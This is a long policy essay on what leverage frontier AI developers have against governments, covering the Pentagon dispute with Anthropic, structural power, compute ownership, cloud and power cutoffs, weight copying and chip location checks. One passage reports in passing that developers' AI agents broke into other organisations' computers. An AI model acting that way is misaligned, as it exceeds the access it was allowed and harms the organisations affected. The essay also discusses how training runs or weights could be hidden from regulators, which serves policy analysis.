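During the Pentagon dispute, employees of rival companies took Anthropic's side. TechCrunch reported on February 27 that more than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed an open letter asking their own leaders to reject the same two uses of AI. OpenAI still announced its agreement that night. In March, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. They argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood the technology. Lin cited the brief when she considered the effect on public debate.

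OpenAI came under pressure from employees and users for accepting the contract. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned on March 7, saying that the company had not thought enough about surveillance and autonomous weapons before making the deal. By then, Altman had conceded that the announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI had added wording to the contract against the domestic surveillance of Americans. The pressure probably contributed to this change, but OpenAI kept the contract.

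Google's history suggests that employees' influence can fade. In 2018 thousands of its workers objected, and several resigned, over Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped the promise. By then other large developers were selling AI to the armed forces, so engineers who objected had fewer other employers to choose from.

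Anthropic's stand may have helped it recruit, but the company was already attractive to researchers. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. If Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's clause, some employees who joined partly because of its principles might have left, so the value of the lost contracts may overstate what it lost by refusing.

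Staff are therefore likely to oppose a developer that refuses a sensible safety rule and support one that refuses to weaken its safeguards. The 1,100 AI workers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for more government involvement. But employees often own shares in their company, so a rule that delays a new model can cost them money. This conflict is sharper at Anthropic now that its shares have a daily price.

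### Voters and officials

Most Americans want AI companies to follow safety rules. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Earlier that year, the Pew Research Center found that 58% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far, while 21% had the opposite worry.

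These polls suggest that politicians can usually attack a company for resisting a safety rule without offending many voters. Anthropic was in a better position in February because it was defending limits on AI. The polls don't show that voters will punish a developer for breaking a particular rule. They asked about rules in general, not about whether a company should obey an order it thinks mistaken. Few people have heard of SB 53, and someone who wants regulation may still care more about prices or health care on election day.

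Officials can hurt a company much faster than voters can. The courts disagreed about whether the measures against Anthropic were retaliation. The measures also affected companies that had taken no part in the dispute. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and now had to redesign products that included Claude. They also feared that the government might treat them the same way.

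A punishment this broad can give a company allies it would otherwise lack. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes AI regulation, saying the case threatened freedom of speech. Officials also had reasons to limit the conflict. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April despite Trump's ban.

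Government investigations are harder to interpret. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* said the commission reportedly wanted documents about accidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

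OpenAI received a subpoena too, although it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the commission said it had demanded testimony from people at other AI companies. Anthropic's subpoena was therefore probably not another punishment like the Pentagon's. Both developers' agents had also broken into other organisations' computers, which gave the commission something to investigate. If a company tells customers that its products are safe and its own tests show otherwise, asking for the test results is an ordinary part of consumer protection.

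Retaliation would be a more convincing explanation if the FTC dropped its questions to OpenAI but pursued Anthropic over similar conduct, or if internal messages mentioned the Pentagon dispute. An investigation is expensive even if it began for good reasons and ends without a penalty. Anthropic told investors that this one could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. A developer thinking of refusing a government request has to consider that other agencies already have lawful reasons to investigate it, and that it may never know why they decided to investigate.

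### When refusal earns a reward

The people who gave Anthropic credit for refusing could understand "no mass surveillance" without a technical explanation, and they could see that the company was risking money for it. A developer that refuses to publish a summary of its training data is unlikely to win much praise, even with a good legal argument. It is also unlikely to lose many customers, because the summary mainly helps authors, researchers and regulators.

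Several companies have defied rules with little damage to their reputations because their customers were not the people harmed. Clearview collected Europeans' photographs unlawfully, but that gives its police customers no obvious reason to leave. The people who breathe the exhaust from xAI's turbines in Southaven are unlikely to be an important part of its market. In both cases, the people affected had to rely on regulators and courts. X's losses in Brazil came mainly from enforcement, after a court blocked the platform.

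Covert evasion is more dangerous to a company's reputation because it deceives people whose trust the company needs, and those who learn of one hidden accident have to wonder what else it is hiding. Cruise paid only about $2 million in penalties for its misleading reports about the accident in which its car dragged a pedestrian. But within three months of the accident, California suspended its permits, its chief executive resigned and it laid off about a quarter of its employees. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business. The suspension and Cruise's existing losses would have hurt it even without the deception.

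A developer that refuses openly can avoid that suspicion, but it still needs enough other business to survive a government's response. Anthropic's executives thought the company could lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers that depended on the Pentagon. It could take that risk because its other business was growing so fast. A smaller developer that earned half its revenue from such customers would have risked between a quarter and a half of its total revenue by taking the same stand, and could have gone bankrupt before a court ruled in its favour.

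## What leverage does an AI developer have that other regulated companies lack?

Anthropic survived the Pentagon's punishment but could not prevent it. To prevent such punishment, a company needs something that the government cannot easily do without. Structural power is the influence a company has because a government depends on its investment or services, even if the company never lobbies.

### Lindblom's "prison"

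The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained this kind of power in *The Market as Prison* (1982, reprinted in Ferguson and Rogers, *The Political Economy*). He wrote that a market society relies on both officials and business people to organise its work. A government can command its officials, but it has to induce business people to build factories and hire workers by letting them expect a profit. When a rule reduces the expected profit, companies invest less and some people lose their jobs.

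Lindblom called this an "automatic punishing recoil" because nobody has to plan it. A manager who cancels an expansion because of a new pollution rule is only being prudent, but voters blame the government for the lost jobs. Officials who expect this may abandon a rule before any company threatens them. In Lindblom's own town, a chemical plant released fumes that irritated people's eyes, and officials were reluctant to stop the fumes in case the plant moved to another state.

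He didn't think business always won. Companies exaggerate how much rules will hurt them, and governments can offer benefits to offset a new burden. The US government already treats AI investment leniently. AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), and the Trump administration has exempted many of them from its broad tariffs.

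A strict rule for every frontier developer could reduce investment across the whole industry. The effect is much weaker when a rule applies to only one developer, because its competitors can take over its customers and keep investing. The industry therefore has more structural power than any company in it, which may help explain why the Pentagon was willing to blacklist Anthropic.

### How much US growth comes from AI?

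The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). AI's share of this growth depends on how economists treat imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys a $40,000 server made in Taiwan, statisticians add $40,000 for investment and subtract $40,000 for imports.

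Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated that technology investment accounted for 50.2% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three Federal Reserve economists, subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Axios reports its result for the first quarter as 0.73 percentage points out of 2.1% growth, or about a third. The paper's estimate for the last quarter of 2025 is only 0.14 points, because imports offset most of the investment.

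The same thing seems to have happened in the third quarter of 2026. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that, excluding data centre construction, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Other estimates vary widely. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a much higher estimate of AI's contribution to recent growth, from an economist at the asset manager Apollo. For 2025, Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates 0.4 points, while Goldman Sachs economists put the net contribution at zero.

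Investment figures that subtract imports are a better guide to the industry's leverage. If companies stopped building data centres, they would also stop importing servers, so American output would fall by less than investment. Other businesses would also use some of the workers and materials that this freed up. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that businesses in parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

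But Baker also thinks that rising share prices, driven largely by AI, have encouraged people to spend more. A rule that caused AI shares to crash could therefore hurt shops and restaurants that have nothing to do with data centres. The investment figures don't capture this risk, and a president facing an election might worry about it more than about lost construction work.

A few companies make most of these investment decisions. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026), all the growth in capital and research spending among listed US companies came from the largest ones that were positive about AI. Many of the biggest spenders are cloud companies such as Amazon, which rent computing capacity to developers. If Anthropic gave up some of its capacity in protest at a rule, Amazon could rent it to someone else.

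### Could the investment move abroad?

Developers could build some of their next data centres in other countries. A Carnegie Endowment report found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but that Gulf states were offering energy and capital to attract developers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that location matters less for training a model than for some other data centre uses, so a developer could train in one country and serve customers in another.

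Each alternative to building data centres in the United States has drawbacks. NYU Stern's *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* describes a video released by Iran's Revolutionary Guards in April 2026 that threatened technology sites and showed OpenAI's $30 billion data centre project in the United Arab Emirates. American companies are also building in Mexico, Brazil and Uruguay, but The New Republic considers it unrealistic to expect all of America's data centres to move south.

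Moving a developer's whole business out of the US against the government's wishes would be much harder than building a new data centre abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the company would have to transfer huge amounts of data, chips and other assets, and that the banks, shippers and cloud providers helping it would risk legal penalties too. A threat to build the next data centre in Abu Dhabi is therefore more believable than a threat to leave the US.

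### Developers compared with four other industries

| Industry | Who controls market entry? | Can the regulator inspect the product? | How easily can the company leave? | How much does the state depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | Usually the company, though governments can restrict a model later | Partly: the EU can demand access, but US testing before release is mostly voluntary | It can block a country within hours, but loses the customers there | Increasingly, for investment, office work and defence |
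| Drug makers | The regulator, one drug at a time | Yes, including trial data and factories | It can withdraw a drug, but loses the sales | Heavily, for patented drugs with no alternative |
| Banks | The regulator, through a licence | Yes, continuously at the largest banks | Slowly, because it must repay or transfer deposits | Very heavily, for payments and credit |
| Defence contractors | The government, as the main buyer and through export licences | Yes, usually under the contract | With difficulty, because it has few other permitted buyers | Heavily, for weapons that only one or two companies make |
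| Online platforms | Usually the company | Partly, through audits and requests for data | It can quickly block a country or remove a feature | Moderately, for public information and advertising |

A drug maker can't sell a new drug until the regulator approves it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it for review. If the drug would bring in $1 billion a year, each month that a dispute delays approval costs the company about $83 million in sales. An AI developer can usually release its model first and argue later, so delay hurts the regulator more than the company.

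Drug makers are also cautious about refusing even an informal request, because they need future approvals. In July 2025 the FDA asked Sarepta, which makes a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, to stop all shipments after patients died. Sarepta initially refused to stop supplying patients who could still walk. It gave in three days later, saying it needed to maintain a good working relationship with the agency. A week after that, the FDA said shipments to those patients could resume.

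Governments depend even more on large banks than on AI developers, but they have prepared for that dependence. Examiners work inside the largest banks, deposit insurance protects most customers, and regulators can take over a failing bank. In May 2023, American regulators seized First Republic Bank and sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same day, so its branches could open as usual. Officials have no similar routine for keeping an AI model running while they replace the company that controls it.

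### Few substitutes for the strongest models

Many models can summarise documents, but a government defending its networks may need the strongest available, because an attacker could be using one just as good. The National Security Agency reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos despite Trump's ban, which suggests that a ban is hard to maintain when officials badly want a particular model.

This advantage usually doesn't last long. A drug company's patent normally lasts 20 years from the application date, although the company spends part of that time testing the drug. An AI developer has no comparable right to stop competitors from building an equally good model, so its bargaining position is strongest soon after it releases a model with an unusual ability and weakens as others catch up.

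Dependence on AI in general may last much longer than dependence on one company. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects restrictions on AI to cause more immediate harm as businesses, armed forces and ordinary people rely on it more. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development. He thinks governments could reduce this harm by letting people keep using existing models while restricting the training of more powerful ones. A hospital that relied on an older model could then keep using it, so its dependence would do little to help the developer resist limits on the next one.

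Government customers can also protect a developer from scrutiny. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who argues that states are reluctant to disclose how well the surveillance and security tools they buy perform. Trade secrets and the confidentiality of investigations then shield the supplier too. Defence contractors have long had this kind of protection, but a frontier developer may sell essentially the same model to a spy agency, a bank and the public. Secrecy that suits the spy agency could make it harder for a regulator to learn about problems that affect everyone else.

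### Who understands the models?

Regulators need technical knowledge to write good rules and tell whether companies have broken them. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that frontier developers increasingly control the expertise needed for effective governance. In the June dispute over Anthropic's models, for example, both the original warning and much of the evidence against it came from AI companies.

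The FDA depends on companies for evidence too, since drug makers pay for most trials of their own products. But the agency can discuss the design of a trial before it begins, and its statisticians can reanalyse the raw results. Everyone involved also broadly agrees on how to test whether a drug lowers blood pressure. Researchers have no equally reliable test for whether a model would deceive its developer or help someone build a weapon. Barnett says that existing benchmarks often miss important abilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk.

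This uncertainty gives developers a lot of influence over the details of a rule. If officials propose banning models above a certain level of hacking ability, they will probably need the companies' help to define and measure that level. A developer could suggest a test that its own model passes easily. The developer could also be right that the officials' test is useless, and an official without technical staff would struggle to tell whether the objection was sound or self-serving.

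Barnett recommends requiring developers to report their accidents, their stocks of chips and their models' abilities, and protecting employees who report problems. He also suggests placing permanent inspectors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Inspectors would see problems earlier than an agency that waits for a published report, though they would still need good tests.

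A government can act without this knowledge, however. Chesterman stresses that states still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and companies. A government that doesn't understand the technology is more likely to ban the wrong model, but the ban still works, as Anthropic found in June.

### Models that a developer uses only internally

While a drug maker earns almost nothing from a drug it can't sell, an AI developer can benefit from an unreleased model by using it inside the company to write software, run experiments and help build its successor. This is called internal deployment. If a government delayed a model's release for six months, and the model made the company's research 20% faster during that time, the company would lose six months of sales but complete 7.2 months' worth of research.

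Rules that apply only when a company releases a model can leave the company's internal use of it entirely uncovered. According to the explanatory text of the EU's AI Act, a model is not on the market if its developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Many uses in AI research could meet that description. A developer could then withhold a model from Europeans, avoid the duties that come with release and still use it to improve the next model it sells them.

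Barnett thinks internal use can be dangerous in itself, because a model that speeds up AI research could help create a much more dangerous successor. Once the model exists, it is also hard to control. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, but the finished model can run on only a few. Even if the company promised to delete it, outsiders might be unable to confirm that no copy remained. Barnett warns that governments might not know a dangerous model exists unless they can look inside companies.

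Some rules do cover internal use. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to address it in their safety frameworks and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. The Commerce Department's June order also applied inside Anthropic, and Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply inside every frontier developer. Officials can therefore write rules for internal deployment, but they will find violations harder to detect than the public release of a forbidden model.

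A developer that avoids a rule by refusing to release a model gives up the revenue from that model, and developers need revenue or patient investors to afford their next training run. Withholding the model would be expensive unless the model's research was extremely valuable.

### Meta, Google and news in Canada

In June 2023 Canada passed the Online News Act, which required the largest search engines and social networks to negotiate payments to publishers whose news they made available. The government argued that these companies were taking most of the country's online advertising revenue while newspapers closed. Meta replied that publishers chose to post links on Facebook and gained readers for free.

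Canada's Online News Act did not apply to a platform that carried no news, so on August 1, 2023, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada. Wildfires forced thousands of Canadians from their homes that month, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau accused the company of putting profits ahead of people's safety. The federal government had already stopped advertising on both platforms, but Meta didn't restore news. It had blocked news in Australia for about a week in 2021 and won changes to a similar law there.

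The block hurt publishers far more than it hurt Meta. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that the country's news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Early traffic data showed little change in how much Canadians used Facebook. Meta had said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, so it could remove news and still offer most of its product.

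Google also threatened to remove Canadian news, but settled in November 2023. It agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to a single organisation that would distribute it to publishers. The government had earlier estimated that Google might owe about C$172 million a year. The settlement gave Google a lower and more predictable bill, and let the government secure money for publishers that they would have lost if Google had removed news as Meta did. Removing news would also have made search, Google's main product, noticeably worse.

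Most frontier developers are in a position closer to Google's. A safety rule typically applies to a whole model, so a company can't remove the regulated part as Meta removed news. OpenAI could avoid such a rule in Canada only by withdrawing the model from all its Canadian customers, many of whom would switch to a competitor. A developer can act more like Meta if the rule covers one feature, such as image generation, or if the developer gives the model away, as Meta did with the multimodal models it withheld from Europe.

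### Replaceable suppliers

The Pentagon's switch away from Claude is the best evidence that AI developers have less leverage than you would expect from their technology. The Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours and had dropped Claude about seven months later. A fighter jet would take far longer to replace, because a competitor would need years to design and build an alternative.

Even so, signing a new supplier was much quicker than removing the old one. Anthropic might have had considerable leverage during the months when the armed forces still relied on Claude, but it could not switch off the installed models and had offered to help with the transition. A developer that supplied its model only through its own servers could do more harm by suddenly withdrawing it, but doing so would also give every other customer a reason to arrange a backup.

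Developers also need governments, because they must get permission to build data centres, which many communities no longer want. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) counted more than 300 state bills on data centres, at least 12 of them proposing moratoriums, and over 140 local groups that were blocking or delaying about $60 billion of investment. According to Fortune (2026), Morgan Stanley warned investors in August that "Capital alone no longer clears a site". Lindblom's recoil depends on voters missing the investment when it goes, but people who expect a data centre to bring noise and higher electricity bills may thank an official who drives it away.

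The industry also needs capital on a scale that few investors can provide. Brookings notes that several frontier developers rely on private investors, including some in the Gulf. An investor will want better terms from a developer that may lose access to a large market or face years of hostility from Washington. The government could also raise the industry's costs directly by ending its favourable treatment of imported hardware. A 25% tariff would add $10,000 to the price of a $40,000 server.

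## Does control of computing power help a developer resist?

A developer that controls a lot of compute has something governments and other companies want. But the computers need electricity and a building, and another company usually owns the building.

### Who owns the chips?

Epoch AI, a research institute, measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a group of chips' peak speed. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of them. Microsoft was second, with just under 3.5 million, according to a repost of Epoch's figures on longform.social. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over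 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest American developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
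| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to companies with enormous numbers of chips, but the laboratories share those chips with search, advertising and, at Google, outside customers. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of its compute. In 2026 SpaceX began renting some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic depends heavily on its competitors for compute, because its suppliers Amazon, Google and SpaceX all develop their own models.

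The owners in turn depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips of all kinds, according to Epoch AI. AI chips also need very fast memory and special packaging that joins it to the processor. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its production of advanced processors. So memory and packaging were the main limits on how many AI chips the industry could make.

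### Compute as leverage

Compute is scarce. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

Chip scarcity helps the companies that own chips more than the developers that rent them. If OpenAI lost its contracts, it would struggle to find 1.7 million H100-equivalents elsewhere, while Microsoft could probably find new customers quickly. A long contract gives a developer some protection against the chip owner changing its mind, but not against a court order.

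Google is in a much stronger position because so many other services run in its data centres. If officials cut the power to a building to stop Google DeepMind from training a model, they might also interrupt email, search and the work of thousands of cloud customers, including Anthropic. They would instead have to order Google to stop the training run and rely largely on Google to tell them that it had.

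A developer with enough compute can also keep working without customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research, including training, and half for inference, which means running finished models for users. If a government forced it to close ChatGPT, it could in principle move the inference chips to research and nearly double its research capacity, which might speed up its next model.

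OpenAI could not hold out for long without revenue, because it planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day. Google and Meta could pay for research with their advertising income. The developers best able to hold out are therefore divisions of large companies, but those companies also have the most other business for a government to threaten.

OpenAI and Anthropic may gain more leverage as they grow. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together probably used less than half. A government that lost access to one of them could still find plenty of compute for a replacement. But if the two companies start with 20% and their compute grows a third faster each year than the world's, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch offers this as an illustration, not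 a forecast. If they reached that share, few other companies would have enough spare capacity to take over their work.

### Compute as exposure

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argue that four properties make compute unusually easy to regulate.

Compute is detectable because large numbers of chips use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. A group of 100,000 H100s, with its cooling and other equipment, draws about 140 megawatts, the same as 110,000 average American homes. Satellites and aircraft can photograph the buildings, as campaigners photographed xAI's turbines, and infrared cameras can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre.

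Computing power is excludable because a seller can refuse to supply a particular buyer. Unlike a new training method, which a researcher can share with everyone for free, a chip can be in only one company's data centre at a time.

It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and estimate how much work they do. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

operations = chips × useful operations per second × seconds

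Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, would take 100,000 of these chips about 29 days, or 10,000 chips about 290 days. A regulator who knows the number of chips and the dates can check whether the number of operations a developer reports is plausible.

Finally, the supply of compute is concentrated in a handful of companies, including ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Officials who want to know where new AI chips are going can start with these companies, while regulators of ordinary software have no similar starting point.

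In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) is more cautious about what regulators can do with these properties today. The EU, the United States and Britain all rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. Power use can reveal a large data centre but can't show whether it is training a language model or simulating the climate. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer that disguises its work.

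Cloud companies already know more about their customers' computing than most regulators do. They record which chips each customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected, because they need this information for billing. Ansari thinks these records could already be used for monitoring. A developer that rents its compute would find it hard to hide a huge training run from its cloud provider, though the provider might have no duty to tell the government.

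### Who could cut a developer off?

A cloud company can stop serving a developer if their contract allows it. Amazon used such a right in January 2021 to stop hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, over violent posts. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks. A frontier developer would need far more equipment than Parler did, so it could be offline for longer. But its contract probably protects it better, and a cloud company that broke that contract without good reason could owe billions of dollars in damages.

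A government that wants to force a cloud provider to act against a developer needs its own legal authority, most clearly a court order. A federal injunction binds a company and anyone who knows about the order and actively helps the company break it, so a cloud provider that kept running a forbidden training job could be in contempt. The president can also block transactions after declaring a national emergency. But the main law that allows this, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign person has an interest, so it would work better against a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia than against OpenAI.

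Officials may be tempted to pressure a developer's cloud provider without using any formal power. The Supreme Court limited this in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), holding that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech on the government's behalf. Hegseth's original ban on doing business with Anthropic, which the formal designations later narrowed, could have cut off the company's compute. Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so they would have had to choose between the military and one of their largest cloud customers.

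Amazon passed a warning about Fable to the White House during the June dispute, which also shows that a cloud company can hurt a developer without cutting off its computing power. A cloud company that tests its customer's models may learn about a problem before any official does.

Electric utilities have less freedom than cloud companies to cut off a developer. In most American states, a regulated utility must serve any customer in its area that pays its bills and follows the approved terms. It can disconnect a customer for not paying or for endangering the network, but not for breaking an AI law. Emergency powers can also allow disconnection. A 2025 Texas law, for example, requires new data centres and other new sites drawing at least 75 megawatts to be ready to disconnect when the grid runs short. A developer would have a strong argument that a safety dispute is not a shortage of electricity,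 so a government would probably need a new statute or a court order to cut off power as a punishment. A developer that generates its own power doesn't depend on a utility, but still needs fuel and environmental permits.

The US Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips. It can require a licence to send them to a data centre abroad, even from Taiwan, if their makers used American technology. It could therefore stop OpenAI from filling its data centre in the United Arab Emirates. But export law gives it no obvious way to stop Nvidia from delivering chips to a company in Texas. To redirect those chips, the government would probably need new legislation or the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put national defence orders ahead of others.

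A ban on new chips would also take time to affect a developer, which could keep using the chips it had and would fall behind only as competitors installed better ones. The June order, by contrast, stopped Anthropic's models within hours because it restricted access to the models rather than to hardware.

### Before and after training

Compute limits work best before a model is trained because, by Barnett's figures, training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips and running the trained model only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the weights, as could a smaller number of newer chips with more memory. Anyone with access to the weights could copy them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes, or carry them away on a portable drive.

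Suppose a government orders a developer not to train a new model. To defy the order, the developer must keep tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months, with a landlord and a source of electricity the whole time. Officials can stop the run by persuading or forcing any one of these suppliers to withdraw. If the order comes after training, officials have to find every copy of the weights and prevent anyone from running them on a cluster small enough to fit in an ordinary office.

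It is hard to confirm that a developer has deleted a model's weights, partly because developers train on many chips at once and save intermediate versions, which leaves copies in many places. Barnett also points out that a developer could extract the weights from secure hardware more easily than an outside thief could.

Barnett therefore favours restrictions before training. In the system he analyses, governments would forbid training runs above a certain size, move large groups of chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track new chips as they leave the factory. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model anyway, governments would also have to monitor how people ran models, even on small clusters, which would be far more expensive and intrusive.

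A few chips can run a model for a few people, but not for a billion. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025, or more than 800,000 H100-equivalents, to serve its users. A government with power over data centres could therefore shut down a developer's business after training, even if it couldn't eliminate the model. That would be enough to punish a company that wanted to sell a forbidden product, but not to stop a company or a thief from using one dangerous model in secret.

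Better training methods also weaken compute limits over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the factor is g, a model that needs C operations to train today will need C/gᵗ after t years.

| | If the need falls 3 times a year | If the need falls 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | About 7 months |
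| From 100,000 chips to 1,000, for a run of the same length | 4.2 years | About 13 months |

A government that wanted to keep restricting the same abilities would have to keep lowering its limit on computing power. Each reduction would cover more companies and universities, and Barnett says the approach would probably stop being feasible at some point. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several distant data centres, which could let a company divide a forbidden run among clusters too small for inspectors to notice.

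Governments, however, are under pressure to raise their limits. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that figure to 10²⁶, because ordinary models keep getting bigger and a fixed limit would soon cover many that are not especially dangerous. Compute alone is a rough measure of risk, since lowering the limit covers more harmless models and raising it misses more dangerous ones.

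But large data centres still matter as algorithms improve. A developer with 100,000 chips can use the same improvements to train an even better model, so the strongest models will probably still need a lot of compute. Limits on compute may therefore restrain the leading developers for longer than they stop others from matching older models.

### Nvidia and location checks

Some American legislators want to use the chips themselves to help enforce the rules. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require makers of advanced AI chips to verify where exported chips are (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers sent more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024.

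In the strictest method under discussion, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore replies too slowly to a computer there, it may be in China, or may just have a slow connection. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill would also allow less intrusive methods, such as inspecting data centres or having companies attest to where their chips are.

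Nvidia objected to building controls into its hardware. In August 2025, its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The company listed MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the products that use its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia called such features a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" and urged American policymakers to drop tracking proposals. Chinese regulators had just summoned its executives over suspicions that some of its chips could report their location, so Nvidia was also trying to reassure customers in China.

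Nvidia's main precedent was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have kept keys that let it read users' messages, but a researcher found a serious flaw the next year and the project failed. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) explains that Nvidia distinguishes such devices from optional software, like the feature that finds a lost phone. Users can turn that software off and its maker can repair flaws in it, but a flaw in the silicon stays there until someone replaces the chip.

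This argument is much stronger against a kill switch than against a location check. An attacker who took control of a kill switch could shut down thousands of machines, while one who defeated a location check would mostly learn or falsify the machines' locations. Supporters of the bill say it doesn't require a kill switch, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the bill, replies that it would direct the Commerce Department to assess whether chips need further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch. These accounts may describe different drafts, but they are compatible, since Congress can decline to require a kill switch now and still ask officials to study one for later.

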